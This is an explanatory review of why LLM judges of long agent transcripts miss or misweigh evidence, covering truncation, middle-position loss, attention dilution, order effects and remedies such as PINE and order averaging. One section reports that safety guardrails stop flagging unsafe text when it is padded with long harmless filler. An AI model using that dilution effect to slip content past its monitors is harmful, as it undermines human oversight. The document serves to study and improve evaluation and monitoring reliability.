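These results are weak evidence about either length or position until someone checks how many tokens the models actually received. The three models appear to lose most of the benefit of the evidence by 32,000 tokens, but their values are suspiciously close to the last row, and it would be odd for models from two different companies to reach nearly identical values through some weakness of their own. The software may have truncated the prompts. Xia left the 32K prompts out of the main comparison because they might be truncated. Truncation at the shorter lengths is only a suspicion, since Xia set the software's context window to 32,768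 tokens, which should have been enough for all but the longest prompts.

### What surrounds the passage matters

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed school maths problems at the end or in the middle of prompts of up to 64,000 tokens. When the rest of a 64,000-token prompt consisted of other maths problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. A benchmark with half its problems in each position would report 52%, which is far from the model's accuracy in either position.

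This result seems to depend on the type of filler. When the filler was encyclopedia and news text, the same model at the same length did slightly better in the middle than at the end, by 2 points. The wrong answers help explain the difference. When the filler was solved problems, 98% of the model's errors in the middle of the longest prompts matched the answer to one of those problems. In most of these cases, the model had apparently answered the wrong problem.

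The design also differs from judging because Zhang and colleagues moved the whole task, including its question, whereas a judge's question normally stays in one place while the evidence moves. They did not test the start of the prompt, so their results show a gap between the middle and the end but can't show a U-shaped curve.

Newer models mostly coped with solved problems as filler. But when the filler was maths problems given without solutions, they all lost accuracy in the middle of the prompt, even when the prompt was an eighth as long.

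| Model | 64K tokens, among solved problems: end → middle | 8K tokens, among unsolved problems: end → middle |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% |

Each percentage is based on 50 problems, so small differences mean little. The large ones are hard to dismiss, and they show that a model can seem unaffected by position with one kind of filler and fail with another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these failures may be better described as interference from distracting questions than as sensitivity to position.

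At 8,000 tokens, leaving the problem in the middle and adding a copy at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal end-of-prompt accuracy. The models could therefore solve the problem despite the filler. At 64,000 tokens, the copy fully restored accuracy in only two of the four models tested. Zhang and colleagues don't offer this as a remedy, because a copy makes the problem more recent, more frequent and more prominent at once.

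Agent transcripts probably resemble the maths-problem prompts more than the encyclopedia ones. A support agent may look up several orders and issue several refunds, all in nearly the same format, so a wrong one is surrounded by similar correct ones. A position sweep that pads a transcript with essays could therefore make a judge look more reliable than it is. Using real steps from similar runs as filler would make the test fairer.

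Developers can't easily look up how a model does on such tests. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-context benchmarks, including needle-in-a-haystack tests, in the main results tables published with four recent flagship models and found none. The tables did include coding and agent benchmarks, but these don't isolate the effect of position.

### Tests of actual judges

None of the experiments so far tested a judge. Duan and colleagues' position results and Xia's come from question answering, Zhang and colleagues used maths and science questions, Du and colleagues added coding, and Khan and T tested text classification. In most of these tasks, the question specifies what to look for. A judge asked whether an agent completed its task has to work out that the card number matters, so it is probably even more likely to miss a badly placed passage.

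Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested judges on long inputs using the LongRewardBench benchmark. Each item has a long text and two responses, and the judge picks the better one, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy by length for four of the judges. Kev-4B is a small decision model with 4 billion parameters.

| Judge | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
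|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% |
| Number of items | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 averaged 81% and showed no downward trend, which is good evidence that not every judge gets steadily worse as its input grows, at least up to 32,000 tokens. Kev-4B started level with the large models and fell to 44%, but that last figure is four items out of nine, too few to show that it did worse than chance or even worse than it did at 32,000 tokens. Its fall from 78% to 59% between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens is based on much more data.

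The items differ at each length, so some of the variation may reflect differences in item difficulty. The figures also come from a single order of the two responses, which matters for Kev-4B because it reversed 38.6% of its verdicts on a different benchmark when the responses were swapped.

Two other judges in the study scored 0% at 64,000 tokens because their context windows held only 32,000. The service rejected the longer items, and Subramanian counted each rejection as an error. On the items they did answer, the two judges were right 73.8% and 70.4% of the time. Rejected requests are easy to notice, unlike Laya's silent truncation.

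Subramanian varied the length of the input but not the position of the evidence within it, so a judge whose performance holds steady as the input grows could still do worse when the evidence is in the middle. The paper's test on 292 web-agent runs doesn't settle this either, because the judges received shortened records, with the agent's reasoning cut to 400 characters per step and the final page to 12,000.

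Another kind of evaluator might be less sensitive to position. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, train models to quote from a long document as they reason, and use a fixed 4-billion-parameter model as a verifier to reward useful quotations. The reward for a quotation s is

r = 1 − ℓ(s | question, document) / ℓ(s),

where ℓ is the verifier's average surprise per token (the negative log-likelihood). If the surprise is 3.0 without the document and 0.6 with it, the reward is 0.8. The verifier already has the quotation and only needs to recognise it in the document, much as Llama did when it copied out evidence that it then failed to use. Even if such rewards were the same at every position, that would be weak evidence that a judge could find an unquoted mistake and weigh it correctly.

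Martin and Roger (2026) found that in transcripts of several hundred thousand tokens, recall (the share of relevant events that a model catches) falls as transcripts get longer and is lowest for events in the middle.

Truncation affects every judge, since no model can use a passage it did not receive. Weaker use of evidence in the middle of a transcript seems common, because it appears in models of very different sizes and designs, but it is not universal. The size of this weakness depends so much on the model and the filler that no general correction is possible for a mistake at step 130. The effect of length also varies, and a large judge may show none on inputs of moderate size. A developer who wants to rely on a particular judge therefore has to run the sweep on that judge, using transcripts as long as those it will grade and recording how many tokens it received.

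## Why position matters inside the model, and attempts to remove it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which information moves between tokens through an operation called attention. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In every layer it computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. Comparing token i's query with token j's key gives a score sᵢⱼ, and the model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

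aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

It then averages the values with these weights and adds the result to token i's vector. This addition, called a residual connection, carries the old vector into the next layer along with the new information. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The model predicts each next word, including the verdict, from the vector of the last token so far. A refund at step 130 can therefore affect the verdict only if attention carries information about it to that token.

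Only two parts of a transformer depend on token order, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*. The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the position encoding represents each token's place in the sequence.

### The causal mask favours early tokens

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the causal mask as turning a fully connected graph of tokens into a one-way graph. Early tokens feed every later token, both directly and through the tokens in between. Suppose there are three tokens, no residual connections, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's vector is an equal mix of all three. After two layers, it is 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third, because the second and third tokens' vectors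 already contained some of the first after layer one.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network with only attention, one head per layer and weights that stay within fixed bounds, the first token's share of every token's context tends to 1 as the number of layers t grows. The share of any later token j is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. Restricting each token to a sliding window of recent tokens slows this convergence but doesn't prevent it.

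Real models don't collapse like this, since they can clearly use more than the first token. The theorem leaves out residual connections, and Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, puts them back for a network that has had no training. With random weights, each token spreads its attention about evenly, as in the three-token example. Let attention have weight α and the residual connection 1 − α in each of H layers. For a very long prompt, the influence on the last token of a token a fraction x of the way through is

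ρ(x) = (1 − α)ᴴ δ(1 − x) + Σᵣ (H choose r) αʳ (1 − α)ᴴ⁻ʳ (ln 1/x)ʳ⁻¹ / (r − 1)!

where r runs from 1 to H. The sum counts the paths that pass through attention in r layers, and it grows without limit towards the start of the prompt. The first term is a spike at the last token, whose own vector can pass through every layer untouched.

Chowdhury calls this curve a U and concludes that the "lost in the middle" pattern exists before training. The formula supports only part of that, because no term in the sum rises with x. Influence therefore declines from the start and is lowest just before the last token, not in the middle. The spike at the end covers only the last token, which in a judge's prompt usually belongs to the instructions rather than the evidence.

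Chowdhury also measured a small 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The untrained version matched the predicted curve almost perfectly. In the trained version, the spike spread back over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens, and the ratio of highest to lowest influence grew from about 100 to about 1,000. The advantage of the start therefore seems built in, while a broad advantage for recent evidence comes with training.

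Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, applied a similar theory to ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They measured how much each layer relied on attention rather than on its residual connection, then used this to predict every token's influence on the output. On average, the predicted influence would have to shift by 9% of the input's length to match the measured influence, compared with 62% for predictions from attention alone. They also proved that influence collapses onto the first token when the sum of λₜ, the weight of attention in layer t, over all layers is infinite, but not when it is finite.

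Most of these measurements used inputs of only 256 tokens. Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. both acknowledge that influence is not the same as accuracy. A card number might have little influence on average but still determine the verdict in the one case where it matters.

### Position encodings weaken distant links

The position encoding ALiBi subtracts a fixed penalty from the attention score for each token of distance between a query and a key. The more common rotary encoding, RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that the score depends on the distance between them. Wu and colleagues show that under certain conditions RoPE also weakens attention between distant tokens, though much less than ALiBi does.

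ALiBi's penalty on distant tokens works against the causal mask. In one analysis, the most influential token after t layers is about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back, where m is the strength of the penalty. With t = 24, that is 228 tokens back for m = 0.1 but only 14 for m = 1. Adding layers moves the most influential token towards the start of the input, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end.

Wang and colleagues found signs of both effects in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave it 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and compared normal runs with runs that blocked attention between documents. The mask generally favoured documents far from the question, while RoPE favoured nearby ones.

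RoPE makes no difference to the average pattern in an untrained network, because rotating random queries and keys leaves them just as random. After training, distance alone can greatly reduce accuracy. In Du and colleagues' test, masked filler halved Llama's accuracy, although it took no attention away from the evidence and did little except move it further from the question.

### Length dilutes attention

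The weights in the attention formula add up to 1, so every additional token competes for a share. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 points higher than each of N equally irrelevant ones. Its weight is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + N), where e⁸ ≈ 2,981.

A relevant token with an advantage of 8 points has a weight of about 0.23 among 10,000 irrelevant tokens and about 0.004 among 800,000. To keep a weight of 0.23 among 800,000, it would need an advantage of about 12.4 points.

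Real models do better than this, partly because irrelevant tokens have unequal scores, and many score so low that they get almost no attention. Some heads also specialise in finding particular content and give it a much larger score advantage. And because a model has many layers, tokens just after the refund can pick up information about it in earlier layers, so the last token can later get that information from them as well as from the refund itself.

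In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured dilution in safety guardrails, models that classify a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. Their SafetyNIAH test surrounds a short labelled text with harmless Wikipedia passages, at total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 13 guardrails, the share of unsafe texts caught fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest, while the share of safe texts correctly passed hardly changed. WildGuard-7B's detection rate for unsafe texts fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, but GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%.

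To separate dilution from length, they also filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe text. Recall then fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of 18 points instead of 51, so they conclude that dilution is the main cause. This control probably overstates the role of dilution, because putting a copy at every position, including the best ones, also removes any position effect.

The researchers also examined the internals of six of the guardrails. As the input grew 128-fold, the final token's attention to the unsafe text fell by a factor of three to five. In the toy calculation, a 128-fold increase in irrelevant tokens, from 250 to 32,000, would cut the weight elevenfold. The models' preference for answering "unsafe" over "safe" fell along with the attention, even after controlling for length. Only 5% of the attention heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention to the unsafe text.

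Two interventions provide causal evidence. Hiding everything except the unsafe text raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%, whereas keeping only the same amount of random filler lowered it to 24.0%. Multiplying attention to the unsafe text by eight in the most selective heads raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing so in random heads had almost no effect. The selective heads therefore affect recall, but strengthening them recovers only a small part of the loss.

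Chen, Wu and Hu offer two remedies that need no retraining. One splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. The other sharpens attention by dividing the scores in the selective heads by a number below 1. In the toy calculation, dividing by 0.5 doubles the advantage to 16 points and raises the weight among 800,000 tokens from 0.004 to 0.92. The measured gains were smaller. With settings adapted to the input's length, splitting raised the six guardrails' average score over five benchmarks by 21.8 points, and sharpening by 12.6.

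Sharpening doesn't change the order of the text, so a developer with access to the model's internals could try it on an ordered transcript. Splitting works for content that is unsafe by itself, but it would miss the wrong refund because the request for card B and the payment to card A would be in different pieces.

### Habits learned in training

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find the right label among eight items. When the answer was equally likely to be at any position, the networks favoured early items, and deeper networks did so more strongly. A U-shaped curve appeared only when the answers in the training data were always at the first or last position. This shows that training data can produce the U shape, but it doesn't rule out an architectural cause in larger models, because these networks had no residual connections.

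Ordinary training text may well have a similar bias. Documents often state their main point early, and the words just before a prediction are usually the most useful for making it. If training text does have this bias, part of the weakness in the middle is learned, and different training data could change it.

### Predicting a flip from the model's activations

In *Will the Judge Flip?* (October 2026), Shaik, Villuri and Doboli tested whether a judge's internal state can show that its verdict depends on the order of the candidates. They gave the model a pair of candidates in one order and recorded a vector from inside it just before it gave its verdict. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier based on a weighted sum of the vector's entries, to predict whether swapping the candidates would change the winner.

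Four open models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters judged 534 pairs from JudgeBench. The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a pair whose verdict flips above one whose verdict doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.621 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.850 for Qwen3-8B. A predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, its margin between the two verdicts, the answer lengths and its first choice scored 0.06 to 0.11 lower. Without further training, the probes scored 0.685 to 0.853 on 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench. Chance reversals don't explain these results, because repeating 100 prompts in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the candidates changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge.

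However, a probe can decode information that the model never uses. For example, the vector might reflect how close the two answers are in quality, which would predict flips without causing them. Shaik and colleagues therefore claim only that flips are predictable. To test whether the vector causes flips, researchers would have to change it and see whether the verdict changes. Developers could use the probe to decide which pairs to judge twice, but Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many calls this would save. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, and it predicts nothing about a judge reading one transcript.

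### Making candidates interchangeable

Most attempts to remove position bias from the model itself make it treat a set of items as interchangeable. This suits two candidate runs in a pairwise prompt, but not the steps of a single run, because their order carries meaning.

In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) tried two such changes on Laya, the small multiple-choice model that drops text beyond its input limit. They listed the options of 951 questions in several orders and counted the questions on which any reordering changed the model's answer. They also gave the model 12 options with identical descriptions, so any preference for a slot would be position bias.

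| Version of Laya | Answers that changed with the order | Most likely slot compared with least likely, 12 identical options |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 25.8% | 4.9 times |
| Fine-tuned, options in fixed order | 11.4% | 1.4 times |
| Fine-tuned, options shuffled | 7.2% | 2.2 times |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled, parallel layout | 0.5% | 1.2 times |

Most of the first improvement came from the extra training data, not from shuffling. Even the difference between 11.4% and 7.2% is uncertain, because flip rates overlapped across several training runs, ranging from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it. The version trained with shuffling also clearly preferred some slots when the descriptions gave it no basis for choosing.

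The parallel layout works much better. It gives every option the same starting position and prevents options from attending to one another. Accuracy was 86.0%, almost the same as the 86.3% with shuffling alone. But these options were short labels, and isolating two long agent runs might reduce accuracy more, because the model could compare them only in the tokens that come after both.

Wang and colleagues propose PINE, a training-free method that lets the candidates attend to each other in both directions but keeps the causal mask within each candidate. When the model computes the vectors for one candidate, it treats that candidate as the last and arranges the others by relevance, with the most relevant nearest. It calculates relevance without position encodings, so the original order does not affect it. The researchers proved, layer by layer, that the output is therefore the same for every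 order of the candidates.

On pairs of reasoning answers from the RewardBench benchmark, PINE improved judging by 8 to 10 points and put Llama-3-70B-Instruct ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It would stop a judge from favouring a run because of where it appears in the prompt, but it would not help the judge find step 130, which would still be in the middle of its own run.

*Set-LLM* (2025) also replaces the mask and the position encodings with versions that ignore the order of the items. Its accuracy did not drop under adversarial orderings, and it beat the strongest baseline on all four benchmarks. It needs one run, whereas averaging over every order of k items takes k! runs, or 120 for five items. Like PINE, it suits candidates, but applying it to the steps of a transcript would discard essential information.

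Adding a bidirectional head changes less of the model. *Compare Before You Pack* (Huang, Li and Xie, 2026) uses one to select evidence from long conversations. In its system, VERNIER, a small causal model reads all 32 retrieved messages and produces one vector for each. Two further layers then compare these vectors in both directions, without position encodings.

On conversations of about 110,000 tokens, reversing the messages changed the share of queries for which all the necessary evidence was selected by 2.76 points without the added layers and 0.22 points with them. But the individual selections still varied with order. The messages chosen in the two orders overlapped by 78.8% with the added layers, barely more than the 75.4% without them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some order dependence remains, because the underlying model is still causal.

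VERNIER can work on an ordered record because each message keeps its date, and the answering model receives the selected messages in chronological order. A judge could use the same arrangement to select relevant steps while keeping them in order. This would only select the evidence, so another model would still have to reach the verdict.

Training can also reward consistency directly. In every third small batch, Huang and colleagues shuffled the messages a second time and penalised any change in their scores. A developer could train a pairwise judge similarly, by rewarding it for picking the same winner in both orders. Agreement couldn't be the whole reward, since a consistent judge can still be wrong. For a single transcript, this kind of reward would make sense only for steps whose order doesn't matter, such as the checks on identity and delivery status. For other steps, it would teach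 the judge to ignore differences in order that should change the verdict.

### Training on evidence at any position

Another approach, which can apply to an ordered transcript, is to train the model to find evidence wherever it is, without changing how it represents order. In *LongCrafter*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 training examples in which each step of the answer quotes the passage that supports it. They used these to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then placed the relevant document at five positions among 20.

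When trained on LongCrafter, both models found the relevant document almost every time, at every position. Versions trained on other synthetic datasets did worse as the document moved later, with accuracy falling as low as 40% for one Qwen version. The LongCrafter versions also gave the most attention to the relevant document, even when it came last.

Finding a document among 20 is much easier than judging a run, and a model can find evidence without using it well. The same Qwen model scored 29% on LongBench v2, a harder multiple-choice test on long documents. The training inputs also averaged about 10,000 tokens, so it is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to a transcript of 200,000 tokens.

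## When the order of the evidence changes the verdict

A judge that finds every relevant passage still has to combine them into a verdict. If that verdict depends on which of two interchangeable pieces of evidence the judge read first, the judge shows evidence-order sensitivity.

The standard that such a judge violates comes from Bayes' rule. Let H be the hypothesis that a run deserves to pass, and suppose the pieces of evidence E₁ to Eₙ are conditionally independent. This means that to someone who already knows whether H is true, one piece reveals nothing about the others. Then

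log [P(H | E₁…Eₙ) / P(not H | E₁…Eₙ)] = log [P(H) / P(not H)] + Σᵢ log [P(Eᵢ | H) / P(Eᵢ | not H)].

The left side is the log-odds of H after all the evidence. Each piece of evidence adds a fixed weight, so the total is the same in any order. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) calls this property path independence.

Pieces of evidence are often not independent. Two complaints may come from the same incident, so the second should add less than the first. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) studies how models should weigh reports given information about which ones share a source. The weight of each report that shares a source depends on the reports before it, but the total should be the same in any order unless the order itself carries information.

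### What a tester can fairly reorder

The order of steps in a transcript usually carries information. A tool result has to follow its call, and an agent may run a second check only because the first one found something. Shuffling such steps creates a different run, which may deserve a different verdict. A fair test of order sensitivity therefore reorders only interchangeable blocks, such as independent checks, separate complaints or unrelated documents.

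Material that seems interchangeable can still refer to its own order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested models on two sets of questions about groups of images, with the images in different orders. Its summary of the results excludes 52 of the 70 questions in one set because their wording referred to an image's position.

A different problem arises when the sources can influence one another. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), a simulated paediatrician's belief in a diagnosis depended on the order in which it consulted three specialists. But the scores for the rheumatologist also varied with which specialist had come before, so the advice may have changed with the order.

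### Primacy and recency

Primacy means giving too much weight to early evidence, and recency means giving too much weight to late evidence. Psychologists studied both in people long before language models existed. The best-known account is Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model. According to *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, the model holds that people anchor on their current belief and adjust it for each new item. The stronger the current belief, the more a given piece of negative evidence lowers it.

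In a simple version of the model, belief S lies between 0 and 1. Negative evidence of strength n lowers it by S × n, and positive evidence of strength p raises it by (1 − S) × p. Suppose a person starts at 0.5 and reads one positive and one negative item, each of strength 0.5. The second item has the larger effect in either order. If the positive item comes first, belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the negative item comes first, belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625.

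If both items are positive, the remaining doubt is (1 − S)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which doesn't depend on the order. The model therefore predicts recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence, as Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) note in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*. It can also produce primacy if later items get smaller weights.

*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditors, who weigh a record piece by piece, a task fairly close to judging a transcript. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model's predictions and found a recency effect when the evidence was mixed. The effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, and it persisted after participants were trained on the task.

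An even simpler kind of recency can reverse a verdict. Suppose a judge starts from even odds and reads four independent pieces of evidence with log-odds weights of +3, −1, −1 and −0.5. These add up to +0.5, a 62% probability that the run deserves to pass, so the judge should accept the run. But this judge keeps only 80% of its running total each time it reads a new piece of evidence.

| Item | Running total, strong evidence first | Running total, order reversed |
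|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 3.00 − 1 = 1.40 | 0.8 × (−0.50) − 1 = −1.40 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 1.40 − 1 = 0.12 | 0.8 × (−1.40) − 1 = −2.12 |
| 4 | 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.5 = −0.40 | 0.8 × (−2.12) + 3 = 1.30 |
| Verdict | Reject | Accept |

The reversed order gives the right verdict, but with too much confidence (79% instead of 62%). If the judge instead gave full weight to the first item and 0.8 times as much to each later one, the results would switch, to +1.30 with the strong evidence first and −0.40 with it last.

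A formula of this kind can describe a language model's choices, even though the model doesn't literally keep a running total. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, fitted one to choices in a guessing game. Each of four buttons showed red or green when pressed. One showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player had 2 to 15 presses to find the 90% button. A memory parameter β describes how the player weighs old evidence. If β is positive, the player is "forgetful", and the weight of each observation is multiplied by e^(−β) every round. The judge in the example has a β of about 0.22. If β is negative, the player is "stubborn" and gives early evidence the most weight.

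The best players, both human and model, had a β near zero, meaning they weighed all rounds about equally. Weaker models were often strongly forgetful or strongly stubborn, though β is hard to estimate for a model that plays almost at random. Guiomar and colleagues inferred these weights from the players' choices and did not replay the same evidence in a different order.

### Experiments that change the order

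Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured how the position of evidence affects the probabilities a model states. They asked models how likely a biological hypothesis was, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The prompt contained ten short experimental results, nine neutral and one compelling, and they put the compelling one in slot 1, 4, 7 or 10.

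They then subtracted the average log-odds for the three later slots from the log-odds for slot 1. They report the difference in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. The last column of the table shows the probability the model would give if the compelling result came first, assuming it would give 50% if that result came later. Ibis0 is a version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities.

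| Model | First slot minus later slots (decibans) | Stated probability with the result first, if 50% with it later |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | 48.4% |

The same result moved four of the models more when it came first. GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect, and the last two models showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. Even the largest of these average effects would change a verdict only in a close case. The classifier had the largest bias even though its forecasts were the most accurate overall, so a model can be accurate on a benchmark and still be sensitive to order.

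Strictly, this is an evidence-position test, since it moves one passage through neutral filler. But with only ten short results, the models probably had no trouble finding the important one. The design is limited instead by its neutral results, which don't conflict with the compelling one, whereas the belief-adjustment model predicts order effects when evidence conflicts.

Igoe and colleagues tested conflicting pairs, made by reversing the direction of a supporting result, but only to see whether the weight of a pair equals the sum of the separate weights. They averaged the two orders to cancel any order effect. The pair's weight differed from the sum by 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-sol and by 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning. Simple addition may not be exactly the right standard here, because two opposite results from what is otherwise the same experiment are hardly independent.

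In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) compared language models with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating a curve from a few points. Both received the same points one at a time and predicted the rest of the curve. The points arrived with the most informative first, with the most informative last, or in random order. After all the points had arrived, the Gaussian process made the same predictions regardless of their order, but the language models' predictions could differ.

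The models' confidence also fell and then recovered as points arrived, reaching its low earlier when the informative points came first. Lei and Cooper treat this dip as a departure from proper updating, because new points can only rule out curves. That seems too strict, since a reasoner who is unsure of the type of curve may rightly become less confident after a surprising point. The Gaussian process couldn't do this, because its assumptions about the type of curve were fixed. The different end states are better evidence of order sensitivity. Lei and Cooper asked for immediate answers without written reasoning, so the results may not apply to a judge that reasons first.

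Paruchuri and colleagues shuffled three to six text passages and asked models questions about them. They tried up to six orders per question and counted a flip if any order changed the answer. Across 18 models, the average flip rate was 41%, and the lowest was 13%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these flips are noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 20% of a set of medical questions when the order varied, but on 11% when the researchers repeated one order.

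*Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) swapped the order of a correct text and a conflicting one and found no consistent direction of bias across six combinations of model and task, with effects between −11.4 and +55.6 percentage points. A developer therefore can't correct for order by always putting the most important evidence last.

Reasoning before the answer seems to reduce order sensitivity. It lowered the first-slot bias by about half a deciban in both pairs that Igoe and colleagues compared, and it brought the memory parameter closer to zero in the button game. When Paruchuri and colleagues raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget from 1,000 to 24,000 tokens, its flip rate on the medical questions fell from 41% to 28%. The flip rate hardly changed on easier questions.

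### Order effects in judges

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly on judges. The researchers gave seven models 98 packets, each with a policy, a conversation and an action that an agent proposed. The judge had to allow the action, block it or refer it to a person. The researchers then reordered the packet's parts without changing their content.

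When the order of the evidence changed, six of the seven judges gave more than one decision on 17% to 91% of the packets. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most stable, did so on 7%. Noise explains little of this, because each of the six gave different decisions on at most 4 of 97 packets when the order stayed the same. The percentages are high partly because each judge saw most packets in nine or eleven orders. When only two random orders of a packet were compared, the six judges changed their decisions in 7% to 47% of cases.

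These are large effects for real judging tasks. But when a policy is moved from before a conversation to after it, the layout of the prompt changes while the order of events inside the conversation stays the same. Moving the article in the summary comparisons by Zarei and colleagues was a similar change.

None of these studies shuffled interchangeable steps inside a full agent transcript and measured whether the verdict changed. The evidence that order affects verdicts on long transcripts is therefore indirect, and comes from short inputs, tasks other than judging, and tests that rearranged the parts of a judge's packet. Some judges of long transcripts are probably sensitive to order, but nobody can yet quantify the effect.

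### Averaging over orders

The obvious remedy is to ask the judge about several orders of the same evidence and average its answers. Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, developed this for yes/no questions with supporting evidence, such as whether a set of passages supports a claim. Let qₖ be the probability of "yes" when the model reads the evidence in order k. The average over m orders is

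q̄ = (q₁ + … + qₘ) / m.

Chlon and colleagues explain why the average can be better than any single answer. Training rewards a model for predicting text well on average, over many texts that present facts in different orders, so it can be close to ideal on average and still be wrong in the particular order it receives. They call this the expectation–realization gap.

The researchers measured order sensitivity with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives an answer. If the model gives an answer 90% in one order and 50% in another, the average loss is 0.40. Averaging the probabilities first gives 70% and a loss of 0.36, so the gap is about 0.04. On 3,059 questions with 3 to 60 short pieces of evidence each, the average gap over 16 orders was 0.104 for Qwen2-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

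Because the logarithm is concave, this gap can never be negative. A positive gap shows that the model's results depend on the order, but it doesn't show that averaging brings the model closer to the truth. In this test, the researchers also scored the model's preferred answer from the original order.

They also expected disagreement between orders to grow with the amount of evidence. If moving a piece from position t to position t + 1 changes the log-odds by at most an amount proportional to 1/t, the maximum total change grows with the logarithm of the number of pieces. Their measurements fit a logarithmic curve, with much smaller slopes for larger models. But the two steepest slopes are hard to interpret. If the logarithm is natural, as elsewhere in the paper, the Qwen2-7B slope of 0.377 implies an increase of 1.13 between 3 and 60 pieces, in a quantity that can't exceed 0.5.

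Averaging works for the forgetful judge in the example. Across all 24 orders of the four pieces, each piece appears in each position equally often, so the average log-odds are 0.738 times the true sum of 0.5, or about +0.37. The judge accepts the run in 16 of the 24 orders, so a majority vote also gives the right verdict.

The cost is one call per order. Six orders of a 200,000-token transcript would take 1.2 million tokens of input.

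### When to abstain

Chlon and colleagues add a rule for deciding when the evidence is too weak to answer. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Let r be the probability of a correct result according to a trusted reference, such as a unit test or a database lookup, and let qₖ now be the probability that the model assigns to that result when it sees the evidence in order k. The "information budget" is the average of KL(r, qₖ) over the orders. The required budget is KL(p*, q_low), where p* is the reliability the developer wants and q_low is the lowest qₖ. The system answers if the information budget is at least the required budget, and otherwise abstains or looks for more evidence.

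In the worked example, the developer wants 95% reliability and the budget is 2.0. If the lowest probability is 10%, the requirement is 1.994, which is within the budget, so the system answers. If the lowest probability is 2%, the requirement rises to 3.519 and the system abstains.

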